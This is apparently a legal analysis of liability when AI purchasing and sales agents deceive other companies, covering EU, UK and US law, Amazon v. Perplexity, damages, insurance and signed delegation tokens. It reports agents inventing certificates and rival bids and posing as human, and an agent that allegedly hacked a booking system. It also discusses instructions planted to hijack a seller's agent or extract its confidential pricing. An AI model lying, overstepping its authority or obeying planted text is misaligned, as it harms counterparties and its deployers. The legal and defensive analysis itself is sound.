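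The directive does not itself give a deceived trader damages. EU countries may give traders more protection, but that protection does not always include compensation. Germany's unfair-competition statute prohibits misleading business customers as well as consumers, but only competitors and consumers can claim damages under it. A German sensor buyer would still need contract law to recover its money.

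The UK kept the same division after leaving the EU. The *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* replaced the old consumer regulations in April 2025. Under the Act, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can now fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court. The Act's schedule of banned practices includes displaying a quality mark without authorisation. The CMA's *Unfair commercial practices guidance* explains these rules to traders.

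The Business Protection from Misleading Marketing Regulations 2008 prohibit advertising that misleads businesses, in much the same words as the EU directive. Misleading another trader can be a criminal offence even without intent, but a business has a defence if it took all reasonable precautions and the cause was a mistake, an accident or something else beyond its control. A seller would have a good chance of meeting that standard if it had tested its agent on 500 questions about certificates and checked its logs every week, but not if it had rewarded the agent for signed orders and never read the logs. The regulations give the deceived company no claim for damages, so its main remedies remain those in the Misrepresentation Act.

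### Misleading whom, if only a program reads the claim?

All these tests depend on how a statement is likely to affect its audience. The seller could therefore argue that it misled nobody because only a program read the message, as it might in response to a misrepresentation claim.

The European Law Institute, which drafts model laws, considered whether the standard for what is misleading should change when consumers shop through AI systems. Its *EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2023) concludes that the standard should stay the same. The trader has a duty not to mislead, whatever the customer uses to read the claim. The customer makes an informed decision by choosing to act through a digital assistant, which then applies the customer's preferences. A court can therefore ask whether the statement would have misled an ordinary customer who read it. The same reasoning applies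 easily to a business buyer, because a business that automates its purchasing does not permit others to lie to it.

In *Belgian Electronic Sorting Technology v Peelaers* (2013), a maker of industrial sorting machines had put a rival's name and product names in its website's metatags, hidden text that search engines read. The EU's Court of Justice held that this was advertising, even though visitors never saw the text, because it could influence them by changing their search results. A false message to an AI purchasing agent has a more direct effect, since it can change what the company buys.

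Imagining how a human reader would understand a statement is a less useful test when people and programs receive different information. Suppose a seller's web page shows "certification pending", while a data field that only purchasing agents read contains "certified: yes". A judge who looked only at the page would find nothing misleading. The sensible approach is to treat the data field as a statement to the buyer too, and ask what a reasonable buyer would understand from it.

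Liability is harder to decide when an agent misreads a true statement. If the seller writes that its sensors are "built to the standard used for certified equipment", a careful engineer would notice that they may not be certified, but an agent might record them as certified. The FTC has long accepted that a business is not liable for every foolish reading, and its standard example is the few people who might think that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But it also judges a claim from the point of view of the group the claim targets, and a claim that misleads a significant minority of reasonable people can be deceptive.

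That approach could work for agents if courts treated purchasing software as part of the audience. Many companies use the same few models, so a single misreading could affect a large share of buyers. In a hypothetical test, an expert shows the sentence 200 times to each of five widely used agents. The seller should not be responsible for occasional errors, such as the agents recording a certificate in 20 of the 1,000 runs. If they record one in 600 runs, however, the wording is likely to mislead the seller's actual customers, and a seller that knows the results has no good excuse for keeping it. No court or regulator appears to have adopted such a test, and the seller could fairly object that it cannot check every sentence against every model.

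The European Law Institute thinks the trader's duty should remain even if the customer's digital assistant could look up the truth, although a seller might argue that the assistant should have checked. If the assistant finds the truth and avoids a loss, the customer has nothing to claim, but a regulator should still be able to punish the attempt. The institute doubts that any assistant will be impossible to manipulate, and the experiments in which agents accepted false claims about costs support this view.

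### When one agent acts for a consumer

Suppose a homeowner in the EU asks a digital assistant to buy four of the sensors for a workshop, for $196 in total, and the seller's agent invents the same certificate. The consumer directive applies even if the seller's agent sends only one false message to one customer. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a Hungarian cable company gave a customer the wrong end date for a billing period, and he paid two providers at once as a result. The Court of Justice held that this could be a misleading practice even though the company had not meant to mislead him, nobody else was affected and he could have found the right date himself. The homeowner may be entitled to compensation, a price reduction or cancellation. The directive gives none of these rights to the business that bought 10,000 sensors after reading the same false claim.

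If the homeowner's assistant lies instead, for example by falsely claiming a student discount, the directive does not help the seller, because it regulates only traders. The seller must rely on contract law and show that the assistant's statement counts as the homeowner's. In 2023 the European Law Institute proposed attributing all of a digital assistant's actions to the consumer who deployed it. Its 2025 model rules are more favourable to consumers, but they have no legal force unless a country adopts them.

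The European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) summarises the main provisions of the model rules. Under article 6, suppliers must design assistants so that the consumer keeps control, for example by confirming a purchase or having a chance to object. Articles 12 and 15 deal with conflicts of interest and require suppliers to warn users about trading partners the suppliers know to be problematic. Article 22 limits attribution when an assistant departs from what one could reasonably expect of it.

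Under article 22, the seller might be unable to hold the homeowner responsible for the false student claim if the homeowner had no reason to expect it. Sophia Tang of Wuhan University raised this kind of unfairness toward traders at the institute's webinar. Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official, warned there that some of the rules might go too far and discourage innovation. The homeowner would have less protection after reading and confirming an order that mentioned the student discount. Published experiments could also weaken the consumer's argument over time, as they weaken the arguments of companies that rely on article 8 of the UN's Model Law.

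The seller might be able to pursue the assistant's supplier instead. The European Law Institute's 2025 *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* covers suppliers' liability to third parties. It is reasonable for the supplier to bear some of the loss, because the supplier can change how the assistant behaves and the homeowner usually cannot.

*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) would let the companies in a deal define an "unexpected outcome" for themselves rather than give one side special protection. It is a working draft that the European Law Institute has not yet approved.

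### The proposed AI AGENT Act

The United States has no comparable rules for consumers' agents, but a bill before Congress would create some. Senator Mark Warner introduced the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* on 21 July 2026, and the Senate referred it to its Commerce Committee.

A U.S. Senate discussion draft from June would require online platforms with more than 50 million US customers to let users shop and manage their accounts through an AI agent of their choice. The agent's provider would have to register with the FTC. The agent could not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause the user foreseeable harm or depart from the user's directions, and it would have to keep records of what it did. Users could not waive these protections. The FTC would treat a breach as a violation of one of its rules on unfair or deceptive practices, and would count each affected user separately when setting a fine.

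These duties protect the agent's user. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner makes a first foray into agentic AI regulation* describes a concern about "double agents", shopping assistants that secretly work for the platform. An agent that invents a rival quote to save its user money is loyal to that user, and the draft contains no general duty to be honest with the seller. The seller is protected indirectly, since a platform could block an agent that repeatedly facilitated fraud, and a lie that exposed the user to a lawsuit might count as foreseeable harm.

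The bill also does not settle when an agent can bind its user, or how consumers, sellers, platforms and providers should share the loss from an unauthorised act (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). It would not cover a sensor order negotiated directly between two companies, because no large consumer platform is involved.

### The certificate and the bluffs

The false certificate in Case 1 fits these laws well. It is a factual claim about the product that a buyer would care about, and Texas lists a false claim of approval or certification as a deceptive practice. The main obstacle is finding a law that the buyer itself can use.

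The invented rival bid in Case 2 supports a weaker claim. The lie could easily affect a reasonable buyer's decision on price, and Massachusetts judges had already condemned a similar one in *Kabatchnick*, where a landlord invented a tenant. In Texas, however, a private claim for deception must match a practice on the statutory list, and an invented bid does not clearly match any. An invented budget supports a still weaker claim, as it does in misrepresentation.

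| | Case 1: false certificate | Case 2: invented rival bid | Case 2: invented budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act | FTC could act if the agent repeats the claim widely | Possible, but less likely | Very unlikely |
| Massachusetts, section 11 | Buyer can sue, but a careless error may not be enough | Buyer has a fair claim | Seller has a weak claim |
| Texas | Buyer can sue if it is small enough | Doubtful | Seller cannot sue |
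| Lanham Act | A competitor may be able to sue | No obvious claimant | No obvious claimant |
| Directive 2006/114/EC and the UK's 2008 regulations | Probably misleading advertising | Arguable | Not covered |

If the sensor buyer is in Massachusetts, it should add a section 11 claim to its misrepresentation claim, because it may then recover its legal fees as well as its loss. The 2008 regulations help a buyer in England less. The buyer can report the seller to the CMA or local trading standards officers, who may stop the agent from misleading the next buyer, but to recover its own money it must claim under the Misrepresentation Act.

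## Agents that hide what they are, or plant instructions for the other side

The lies in the sensor cases concern the goods, the price or a company's bargaining position. An agent can also mislead the other company by posing as a person or an ordinary web browser. Some messages contain instructions that take control of the other side's agent rather than persuade it. The leading lawsuit over a disguised agent, *Amazon v. Perplexity*, has mainly concerned hacking law, and no court has yet decided whether the disguise was a misrepresentation.

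### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Perplexity's Comet browser has an optional AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. Browsers identify themselves to websites with a line of text called a user-agent string, and Amazon alleges that Comet sent Google Chrome's. In a letter dated 31 October 2025, Amazon told Perplexity to stop "disguising Comet as a Google Chrome browser" and to identify its agents (*Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025). Amazon sued four days later. In its complaint, quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), it called Perplexity's conduct a trespass carried out with code.

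Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking statute, and a similar California law. The CFAA applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and obtains information from it. Perplexity answered that its software acts for the customer and, according to Payments Dive, accused Amazon of not believing in people's "right to hire labor" or to have an assistant.

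On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues. She found strong evidence that Comet had entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in Search Engine Journal). A 2016 Ninth Circuit decision, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, supported her. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that under that decision a platform can revoke a third party's access even if users have shared their passwords with it. The Ninth Circuit paused the injunction before it took effect.

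On 4 August a three-judge panel threw out the injunction. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the technical facts that decided the appeal. The Assistant sends screenshots from the customer's computer to Perplexity's servers and receives navigation instructions back, but only the customer's browser communicates with Amazon. The judges called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" and concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. The California claim failed for the same reason. According to *Tool or Intruder* (Ropes & Gray, 2026), the judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make people criminals merely for using an AI browser.

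MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the full court refused Amazon's request to rehear the appeal. The case continues before Chesney. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something its own servers contradicted, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The accusation could matter a great deal if it concerns whether Perplexity's servers contact Amazon's directly, because the August ruling depended on their not doing so. Chesney does not appear to have ruled on the new complaint by early December.

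The panel did not decide whether Comet should have identified its agent. It also said that it was not addressing tort claims and that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon now relies more on contract. When it blocked Meta's AI assistant, Muse, in September, it told customers that an unauthorized agent violated the conditions they had accepted. Contract claims can be worth bringing. As Ropes & Gray note, the data company hiQ defeated LinkedIn's hacking claim at an early stage, but a court later found that hiQ's scraping and fake profiles had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

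The ruling moves the risk towards deployers. If the sensor buyer's agent runs on the buyer's computers and logs in to the seller's ordering portal, the buyer is accessing the portal. The developer is more exposed if the agent runs on the developer's servers and contacts the seller directly. In a comment published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), law professor Eric Goldman suggests that a developer could also become the legally relevant actor by doing more to help its users, though it is unclear how much more.

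A buyer with a valid login probably does not commit a hacking offence just by using an agent where the portal's terms require a human. In *Power Ventures*, the court held that breaking a website's terms is not enough. But if the seller has cancelled the login and the buyer's staff send the agent back under another name, the disguise is good evidence that they knew they had no permission.

### When the disguise is a misrepresentation

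An agent that signs its messages with the buyer's company name and never mentions that it is software has said nothing false. In two English cases, the courts treated silence about a buyer's identity differently from a lie about it. In *Dyster v Randall* (1926), a man who knew that a landowner would not sell to him arranged for someone else to buy the land without mentioning him. The court enforced the contract because the buyer had kept quiet but had not lied. In *Archer v Stone* (1898), the seller asked whether the buyer was acting for a particular person, and the buyer falsely said no. The court refused to enforce the sale.

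An agent that answers "Yes, I'm a person" has therefore made a false statement of fact, but the statement must also be material. In the sensor deal it often would not be, because the seller knows which company it is dealing with and is wrong only about whether a person or an AI is writing the messages. A seller paid in full for working sensors would have difficulty showing that this mistake mattered.

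The seller's policy can make an AI agent's false claim to be human material. Under section 162 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a statement that would not sway a reasonable person is still material if the speaker knows it is likely to persuade this particular listener. Suppose the seller gives $1 off each sensor to buyers whose staff negotiate in person or by phone, because those buyers rarely cancel. If the buyer's voice agent claims to be an employee and gets the discount on 10,000 sensors, the lie costs the seller $10,000. A clear notice that the seller does not deal with AI agents would also help to prove materiality.

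Under that test, Comet's identity was material to Amazon, which had told Perplexity that it would not allow the agent. It is less clear whether the user-agent string was a false statement, because these strings don't reliably identify a browser. Almost all of them begin with "Mozilla", a name left over from the 1990s. Amazon would also have to prove that it lost money by relying on the string. A Comet customer pays the same price as anyone else, so the loss would more likely come from reduced advertising revenue or the cost of detecting agents.

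Concealment can also keep a human employee from discovering a legal right. Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act provides a right to undo an error made while dealing with an electronic agent, but an employee who thinks a person at the other company is typing the replies has no reason to look for it.

### Duties to disclose a bot

California's bot law has applied since July 2019. As enacted, it prohibits using a bot to communicate online with a person in California with intent to mislead them about whether it is a bot, in order to encourage a sale by knowingly deceiving them about the message's content. Anyone who clearly discloses that they are using a bot is not liable under the law.

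The law defines a "person" to include companies, so it does not exclude sales between businesses, but it is hard to apply to the sensor deal. "Online" means on a public-facing website or application, which probably leaves out private messages between a purchasing system and a sales system. The law also requires an intention to mislead and a knowing deception, which are as hard to prove as in a fraud claim if the other company never told its agent to pose as a human. The law does not itself create a right to damages, though a breach could support a claim under California's broader unfair-competition law.

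A provider can breach article 50 of the EU's AI Act without intending to deceive anyone. Since 2 August 2026, providers of AI systems meant to interact directly with people have had to design them so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Axios reports that the EU has begun enforcing the Act. A breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

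A sales manager who messages a buyer's agent is a natural person, so the duty can apply even though both parties are businesses. It does not apply to messages that only another agent reads. The duty falls on the provider, usually the developer, and not on a company that merely deploys the agent. The article does not make a contract voidable or entitle the other side to compensation. A seller could still cite a missing notice as evidence that it did not know it was dealing with software, but it would have to rely on contract law to escape the deal.

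### Planted instructions

A company can send another company's agent text that the agent treats as an instruction from its own deployer. Suppose the sensor buyer's staff do this deliberately, and the seller's agent confirms all 10,000 sensors at $30 each, for a total $120,000 below the seller's minimum.

When a buyer plants instructions for the seller's agent, misrepresentation is usually the seller's best ground for cancelling the sale. The planted text passes off the buyer's words as the seller's own instructions, which is a false statement about where they came from. That answers an objection the buyer may raise, that a command is neither true nor false. Under *FleetPro*, the statement can count as a misrepresentation even though only a machine received it. If the buyer's staff planned this, the seller also has strong evidence of fraud.

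The seller could argue instead that it never agreed. Under the objective theory, a buyer can rely on an apparent acceptance only if it reasonably believes the acceptance is real, and this buyer knows that its own text produced it. Chris Bakke had the same problem when he dictated a chatbot's promise to sell him a Tahoe for $1. American contract law also gives no effect to a signature if someone physically forces the signer's hand, which is a fair comparison. But the contract would then be void, not voidable, so a third company that had innocently bought the sensors from the buyer could lose them.

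Hacking law fits better when the planted text makes an agent disclose or alter data. If the seller's agent reveals its $42 minimum price from a confidential file, the buyer has obtained information from a file it could not have opened itself. The buyer would cite *Amazon v. Perplexity*, where sending instructions to a browser did not amount to entering Amazon's servers. But Comet's users had chosen the Assistant and asked it to shop, while the sensor seller never asked the buyer to direct its agent. If the agent is a tool, the buyer has used it without the seller's permission.

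Another part of the CFAA covers anyone who intentionally causes damage by knowingly sending information or a command, and damage includes impairing the integrity of data. That could apply if the planted text changed the prices stored in the seller's system, but probably not if the seller's agent merely accepted a bad offer. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 uses broader language. It is an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to access data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The Act gives the victim no claim for damages, so an English seller would still sue for misrepresentation or breach of confidence.

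If both companies trade through a platform whose terms prohibit planted instructions, the platform can stop the conduct quickly by suspending the buyer, without having to prove fraud. Recovering $120,000 under those terms is less certain, because the seller can enforce them itself only if their wording allows it.

There appears to be no filed case in which one company's trading agent planted instructions for another's. In the closest case, OpenEvidence, which runs an AI system for doctors, sued its competitor Pathway Medical in Massachusetts in February 2025. It alleged that a Pathway executive had used false credentials to gain access and then entered text designed to extract the system's confidential instructions. Its claims included violations of the CFAA and trade-secret law. The case differs from one between trading agents because a person allegedly typed the instructions, and did so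 to obtain information rather than a sale.

An agent might also write such text without being told to. Axios describes an Australian user whose agent, asked to get him into a full fitness class, allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) discusses a more serious incident, in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. As of 30 July 2026, the firm knew of no criminal CFAA case over hacking by an autonomous agent. It expects courts to ask whether the intrusion was a foreseeable result of a vague instruction, and whether the deployer ignored earlier warnings. In November, California sued OpenAI over the break-in, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made it foreseeable.

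The CFAA requires intent or knowledge, and foreseeability seems closer to negligence, so a company whose agent acted unexpectedly has a good defence to a hacking claim. Its defence to rescission is much weaker, because rescission does not depend on what its staff knew.

### When weak defences reduce the claim

The buyer will argue that a better-protected agent would have ignored the text, and that no human salesperson would have obeyed an order hidden in a customer's message. This argument should rarely defeat the seller's claim to cancel the sale. The courts in *Cousineau* and *Redgrave* let careless buyers rescind, and it would be odd to protect a seller less when the buyer wrote the text specifically to exploit its software.

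English courts similarly refuse to reduce fraud damages when the victim was also at fault. In *Standard Chartered Bank v Pakistan National Shipping* (2002), a bank paid more than $1.1 million on shipping documents that carried a false date. The bank had itself lied to another bank about when it received the documents, yet the House of Lords did not reduce its damages. American law likewise does not let a fraudster use the victim's ordinary negligence as a defense, though a claimant cannot justifiably rely on something obviously false. The buyer would argue that its text was obviously false to any human. A court should give that argument little weight, because the buyer chose a message that it expected software to obey.

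The seller may recover less if the buyer was only careless. Suppose the buyer's agent wrote the text unprompted, and the buyer has already built the sensors into its machines. The seller could otherwise have sold the sensors for $45 each, so it has lost $150,000. An American court hearing a negligent misrepresentation claim may compare the two companies' fault. If it puts 30% of the blame on the seller, the seller recovers $105,000. In *Gran Gelato v Richcliff* (1992), an English judge accepted that a court can reduce damages under section 2(1) of the Misrepresentation Act when the defendant would also be liable in negligence, but made no reduction because the defendant had intended the claimant to rely on its answer.

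A seller should not lose money merely because somebody found a new way past its agent's safeguards. Its case is weaker if the developer had warned it of that exact flaw and offered a fix, or if it let the agent confirm any price without a check in the order system. Poor safeguards are a bigger obstacle when the seller brings a hacking claim over confidential data. Ropes & Gray note that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) gives most protection to data behind a technical barrier such as a password. A seller that left its price floor where any customer could read it may be unable to show unauthorised access.

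Once the seller discovers the deception, it must take reasonable steps to limit its loss, even if the buyer acted fraudulently. If a manager reads the log on Monday but leaves the agent running, and the agent accepts a second $30 order on Thursday, the seller will probably bear the loss on that order.

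## Who pays, how it is proved, and what contracts can settle in advance

A deceived company that establishes liability must still prove how much it lost and find a defendant that can pay. In Case 1, the buyer paid $49 each for 10,000 sensors that lacked the promised safety certificate. Suppose a certified sensor is worth $52, and factories that do not need the certificate pay $30 for an uncertified one (the earlier fraud example assumed $15).

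### Three ways to measure the loss

The buyer can claim the difference in value between the sensors it was promised and the ones it received. Certified sensors would have been worth $520,000 and the ones it received are worth $300,000, so its loss is $220,000. Lawyers call this measure the benefit of the bargain. It is the usual measure for breach of warranty under both the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in the United States, and England's Sale of Goods Act 1979.

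The out-of-pocket measure is the $490,000 price minus the value of what the buyer received, which comes to $190,000. English courts use it for deceit and for claims under section 2(1) of the Misrepresentation Act. New York courts normally use it for fraud too, although many other states allow the larger figure. This difference matters less for goods, because section 2-721 of the Code gives a defrauded buyer the same remedies as a buyer suing for breach of warranty.

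The table compares both measures with rescission.

| Claim in Case 1 | Calculation | Buyer receives | Buyer keeps the sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of warranty, or fraud in many US states | $520,000 − $300,000 | $220,000 | Yes |
| Deceit or section 2(1) in England; negligent misrepresentation in the US | $490,000 − $300,000 | $190,000 | Yes |
| Rescission | Refund of the price | $490,000 | No |

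Rescission leaves the buyer $190,000 better off, the same as the out-of-pocket measure. Although the refund is much larger, the buyer must return goods worth $300,000. But if the price of uncertified sensors falls to $20 each before the buyer cancels, rescission is worth $290,000, because the seller takes back the goods at their lower value.

Benefit-of-the-bargain damages exceed out-of-pocket damages only if the goods, as promised, were worth more than the buyer paid. If certified sensors had been worth only $45, the buyer would recover $150,000 on the warranty claim but still $190,000 on the out-of-pocket claim.

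None of these calculations works well for Case 2, where an invented rival bid raises the price from $45 to $48. The buyer paid $48 for a certified sensor worth $52, so it has lost nothing when price is compared with value. Its complaint is that it would have paid $30,000 less without the lie. The English Court of Appeal accepted a similar complaint in *Clef Aquitaine v Laporte* (2000). A supplier had lied about its lowest prices, and the deceived distributor recovered damages for the better terms it would have obtained, even though its contracts had been profitable. A New York court that applied the out-of-pocket rule strictly might award nothing, even if the buyer proved fraud.

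The buyer may also claim for further losses, such as the cost of the $1.6 million recall described earlier. In a contract claim, it can recover only losses of a kind the seller had reason to foresee, and the seller's terms may exclude even those.

### Claims against the developers

Suppose the seller pays the buyer $220,000 and then tries to recover the money from the developer of its sales agent, to whom it pays $36,000 a year. The developer will first dispute the amount. The seller received $490,000 for sensors it could honestly have sold for $300,000, so most of the $220,000 was money it should never have had. After compensating the buyer, it still has $270,000, which leaves it only $30,000 plus legal fees worse off than if it had sold honestly. If it must also pay for the recall, its loss is $1.63 million.

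The next obstacle is the developer's contract. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) explains that suppliers typically provide such software "as is" and disclaim responsibility for its accuracy. Many contracts also tell customers not to rely on the output, even though the product itself acts on that output. These contracts commonly exclude lost profits and indirect loss, and cap liability for other losses at the fees paid. With a cap of one year's fees, the seller could recover at most $36,000 of its $1.63 million.

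An indemnity, which is a promise to cover claims that others bring against the customer, seldom helps. According to Clifford Chance, indemnities usually cover intellectual-property claims and rarely extend to an agent's own acts.

The law firm treats many of the likely losses as indirect. English judges have often limited that word to losses that arise from special circumstances, so the compensation paid to a misled customer might count as direct. An English court can also refuse to enforce an unreasonable cap in a supplier's standard terms. In Case 3, however, the seller complains that its agent sold too cheaply, and an exclusion of lost profits clearly covers that loss.

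The buyer has no contract with the seller's developer, and courts in both countries rarely let one company sue another in negligence for purely financial loss unless the defendant took on some responsibility towards the claimant. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* suggests that a provider that carries out transactions for a customer might instead be liable as the customer's legal agent. That argument is strongest when the provider runs the negotiation as a service, like the sales firm in the earlier discussion of authority, and much weaker when it only licenses software that the seller configures and runs.

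The buyer could also bring a claim against the supplier of its purchasing agent, because the agent never checked the certifier's public register. That claim would succeed only if the supplier had promised in the contract that the agent would make such checks. The supplier's terms probably contain the same disclaimers and a similar liability cap, so the claim is worth pursuing mainly if the seller is insolvent.

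Clifford Chance expects large customers to negotiate higher liability caps and wider indemnities, as they did when online software was new, but a company buying an off-the-shelf agent may have to accept the standard terms. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, providers manage their risk through contract terms, features that prevent errors, and logs of what the agent did. Deployers therefore bear most of the loss for now.

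### What insurers exclude

Insurers are now writing explicit terms about AI, more often to exclude it than to cover it, so a deployer's insurer may not pay. The law firm Fenwick explains that insurers used to cover AI risks without mentioning them. For example, a cyber policy might cover a data breach involving an AI system, and a technology errors-and-omissions policy, which covers financial loss from faulty work, might cover a software failure.

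The best-known AI exclusions are standard forms for commercial general liability policies, dated January 2026. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes the broadest, CG 40 47, which removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. Its definition of generative AI includes any trained system able to create text, so a negotiating agent falls within it. By July, insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the forms, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

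These exclusions matter less to the sensor companies than the publicity suggests. A buyer that overpaid has suffered no injury or property damage, so a general liability policy would probably not have covered its claim anyway. The exclusions could matter if an uncertified sensor failed and started a fire, since the insurer might trace the fire to the agent's false statement.

They could also matter if the agent lied about a competitor. General liability policies usually cover disparagement of another company's goods as an advertising injury. A narrower form, the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes that cover for injury "arising out of" generative AI. A seller whose agent falsely told buyers that a rival had lost its certificate would then have to pay for its own defence.

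Errors-and-omissions cover is more relevant to a false certificate, but *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that AI exclusions are spreading through those policies too. Even without an AI exclusion, such policies often exclude dishonesty and contractual guarantees. A seller could therefore have cover for a negligence claim but not for a warranty claim over the same message. Replacement cover is scarce. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) found 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force, and no product from the regulated "admitted" market to replace the cover they removed.

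### Why the EU's product liability rules do not help

A deceived company cannot use the EU's revised product liability rules to sue an AI developer without proving fault, because articles 1 and 5 of *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) give compensation only to natural persons. The directive does treat software as a product, and it covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. (The original text said "after 9 December", and a correction in May 2026 moved the start a day earlier.)

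The type of loss is a second obstacle. Article 6 covers death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss of data not used professionally. According to the recitals, which explain the legislators' aims, pure economic loss does not by itself trigger liability (European Union, *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council*, text dated 25 September 2024). The Directive therefore covers neither the $220,000 in Case 1 nor the $30,000 in Case 2.

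A company can use the directive only through an individual's claim. If an uncertified sensor fails and injures a worker, the worker can sue the sensor's manufacturer, and an insurer that has compensated the worker may be able to take over the claim. A manufacturer that pays can seek a contribution from others liable under the directive. To include the AI developer, the manufacturer would have to show that the negotiating software was itself unsafe, which is difficult when the software's only fault was a false statement about another product.

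The directive leaves other claims alone, so a deceived company in the EU can still sue under national contract and tort law.

### Getting the other side's logs

Both companies should have copies of the messages their agents exchanged, but the disputed facts are usually in records that only one side has, such as the agent's instructions, the documents it read, earlier complaints and the model version. The buyer in Case 1 needs the seller's records to prove fraud. It also needs its own records to rerun its agent and show that the certificate claim affected the decision.

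American litigants can demand relevant documents from each other, and English courts can order disclosure. Both systems cover documents a party controls as well as those it holds. If the seller has a contractual right to its developer's logs, the buyer can probably obtain them through the seller. Without that right, the buyer may need a separate order against the developer, perhaps in another country. Clifford Chance warn that many contracts give deployers no right to logs or to the supplier's help with an investigation. Without these rights, a seller may also be unable to defend itself, even if its agent did nothing wrong.

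The records may be deleted before anyone asks for them. If the developer deletes logs after 30 days and a factory inspection reveals the missing certificate after nine weeks, the best evidence will already be gone. An American federal court can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the party that lost them meant to deprive its opponent of them. Routine deletion before anyone expected a lawsuit does not meet that test.

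The companies could deal with this in their contract by agreeing to keep messages, instructions, settings, retrieved documents and model versions for six years, and to exchange digitally signed copies of the messages so that neither can alter them later. They could also borrow from article 10 of the product liability directive, under which a court presumes that a product is defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence. A sales contract could provide that, if a company cannot produce its agent's records, the other side's account of what they contained stands unless the company disproves it.

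### Signed proof of an agent's authority

A merchant that cannot show that a cardholder authorised a purchase may have to refund it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine observed in *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) that the industry had no accepted way to prove authorisation when an AI agent started the payment.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a solution based on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the systems that let someone use an existing account to log in to another website. Their system has three digital tokens:

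- an ID token that identifies the person giving the authority
- an agent-ID token that identifies the software and can describe its abilities and limits
- a delegation token, which the person signs, linking the other two and stating what the agent may do and until when

The other side's system can check the signatures before dealing with the agent. South and colleagues consider this more secure than putting the information in a user-agent string, the kind of browser label at issue in *Amazon v. Perplexity*.

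In the sensor deal, a sales manager could sign a token that lets the agent accept orders of up to 20,000 units at no less than $39.20 each, or 80% of list price. In Case 3, the buyer's system would check the $34.30 price against the token and find that the agent had no authority to accept it. The buyer could then no longer claim that it reasonably believed the agent had that authority. The seller should not put its real $42 minimum in the token, because the buyer would then know the lowest price the seller would accept.

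Ordinary software can easily check a numerical limit, unlike an instruction such as "offer only reasonable discounts". South and colleagues propose having a language model translate plain instructions into precise permissions, which a person then approves. They acknowledge that the model may mistranslate an instruction and that the person may miss the error. Someone might also trick the model into granting broader permissions than the company intended. When two agents work together, the second could reply with a precise statement of the permissions as it understands them, and both sides could log it.

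A delegation token proves that the agent may speak for the seller, but not that what it says is true. In Case 1, every signature could be valid and the safety certificate still invented. Verifiable credentials, which South and colleagues discuss, would help there because an issuer signs a claim about someone or something. If the certifier signed a credential for each approved sensor model, the buyer's agent could refuse any certificate without a valid signature. The seller could sign customers' discounts in the same way, which would have prevented Case 3. No third party can certify a company's private budget, so credentials do little about the bluffs in Case 2.

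### Draft contract terms from the European Law Institute and UNCITRAL

The two organisations are developing standard terms that companies could put in a framework agreement, or that a trading platform could put in its rules. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner wrote the working draft of 28 May 2026. It is meant to let companies adopt the substance of UNCITRAL's Model Law by contract, without waiting for legislation.

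**Eligible systems.** The companies first decide which systems may negotiate. They can name them, set technical or functional requirements, or allow any suitable system. Naming a specific version has some value because one Claude model largely stopped inventing rival bids in the vending tests, but its successor invented them again.

Each company warrants that it uses an eligible system, and the draft offers three consequences if it does not. The system's actions may fall outside the agreed terms, its use may be a breach of contract, or the company may be bound by what the system does and have to compensate the other side for any loss. The last option helps a deceived company most, because under the others it would have to ask a court to decide what the action meant or what the breach cost.

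**Settings.** Each company must also set its agent to follow any limits in the contract, and warrants that it has done so. If the contract requires a human to confirm any price below $39.20 and the seller never enters that limit, the seller has broken this warranty, even if the sale does not bind it.

**Validity.** Neither company may challenge a deal solely because no human supervised the system. Either can still challenge it on other grounds, so the seller in Case 3 could cancel for misrepresentation.

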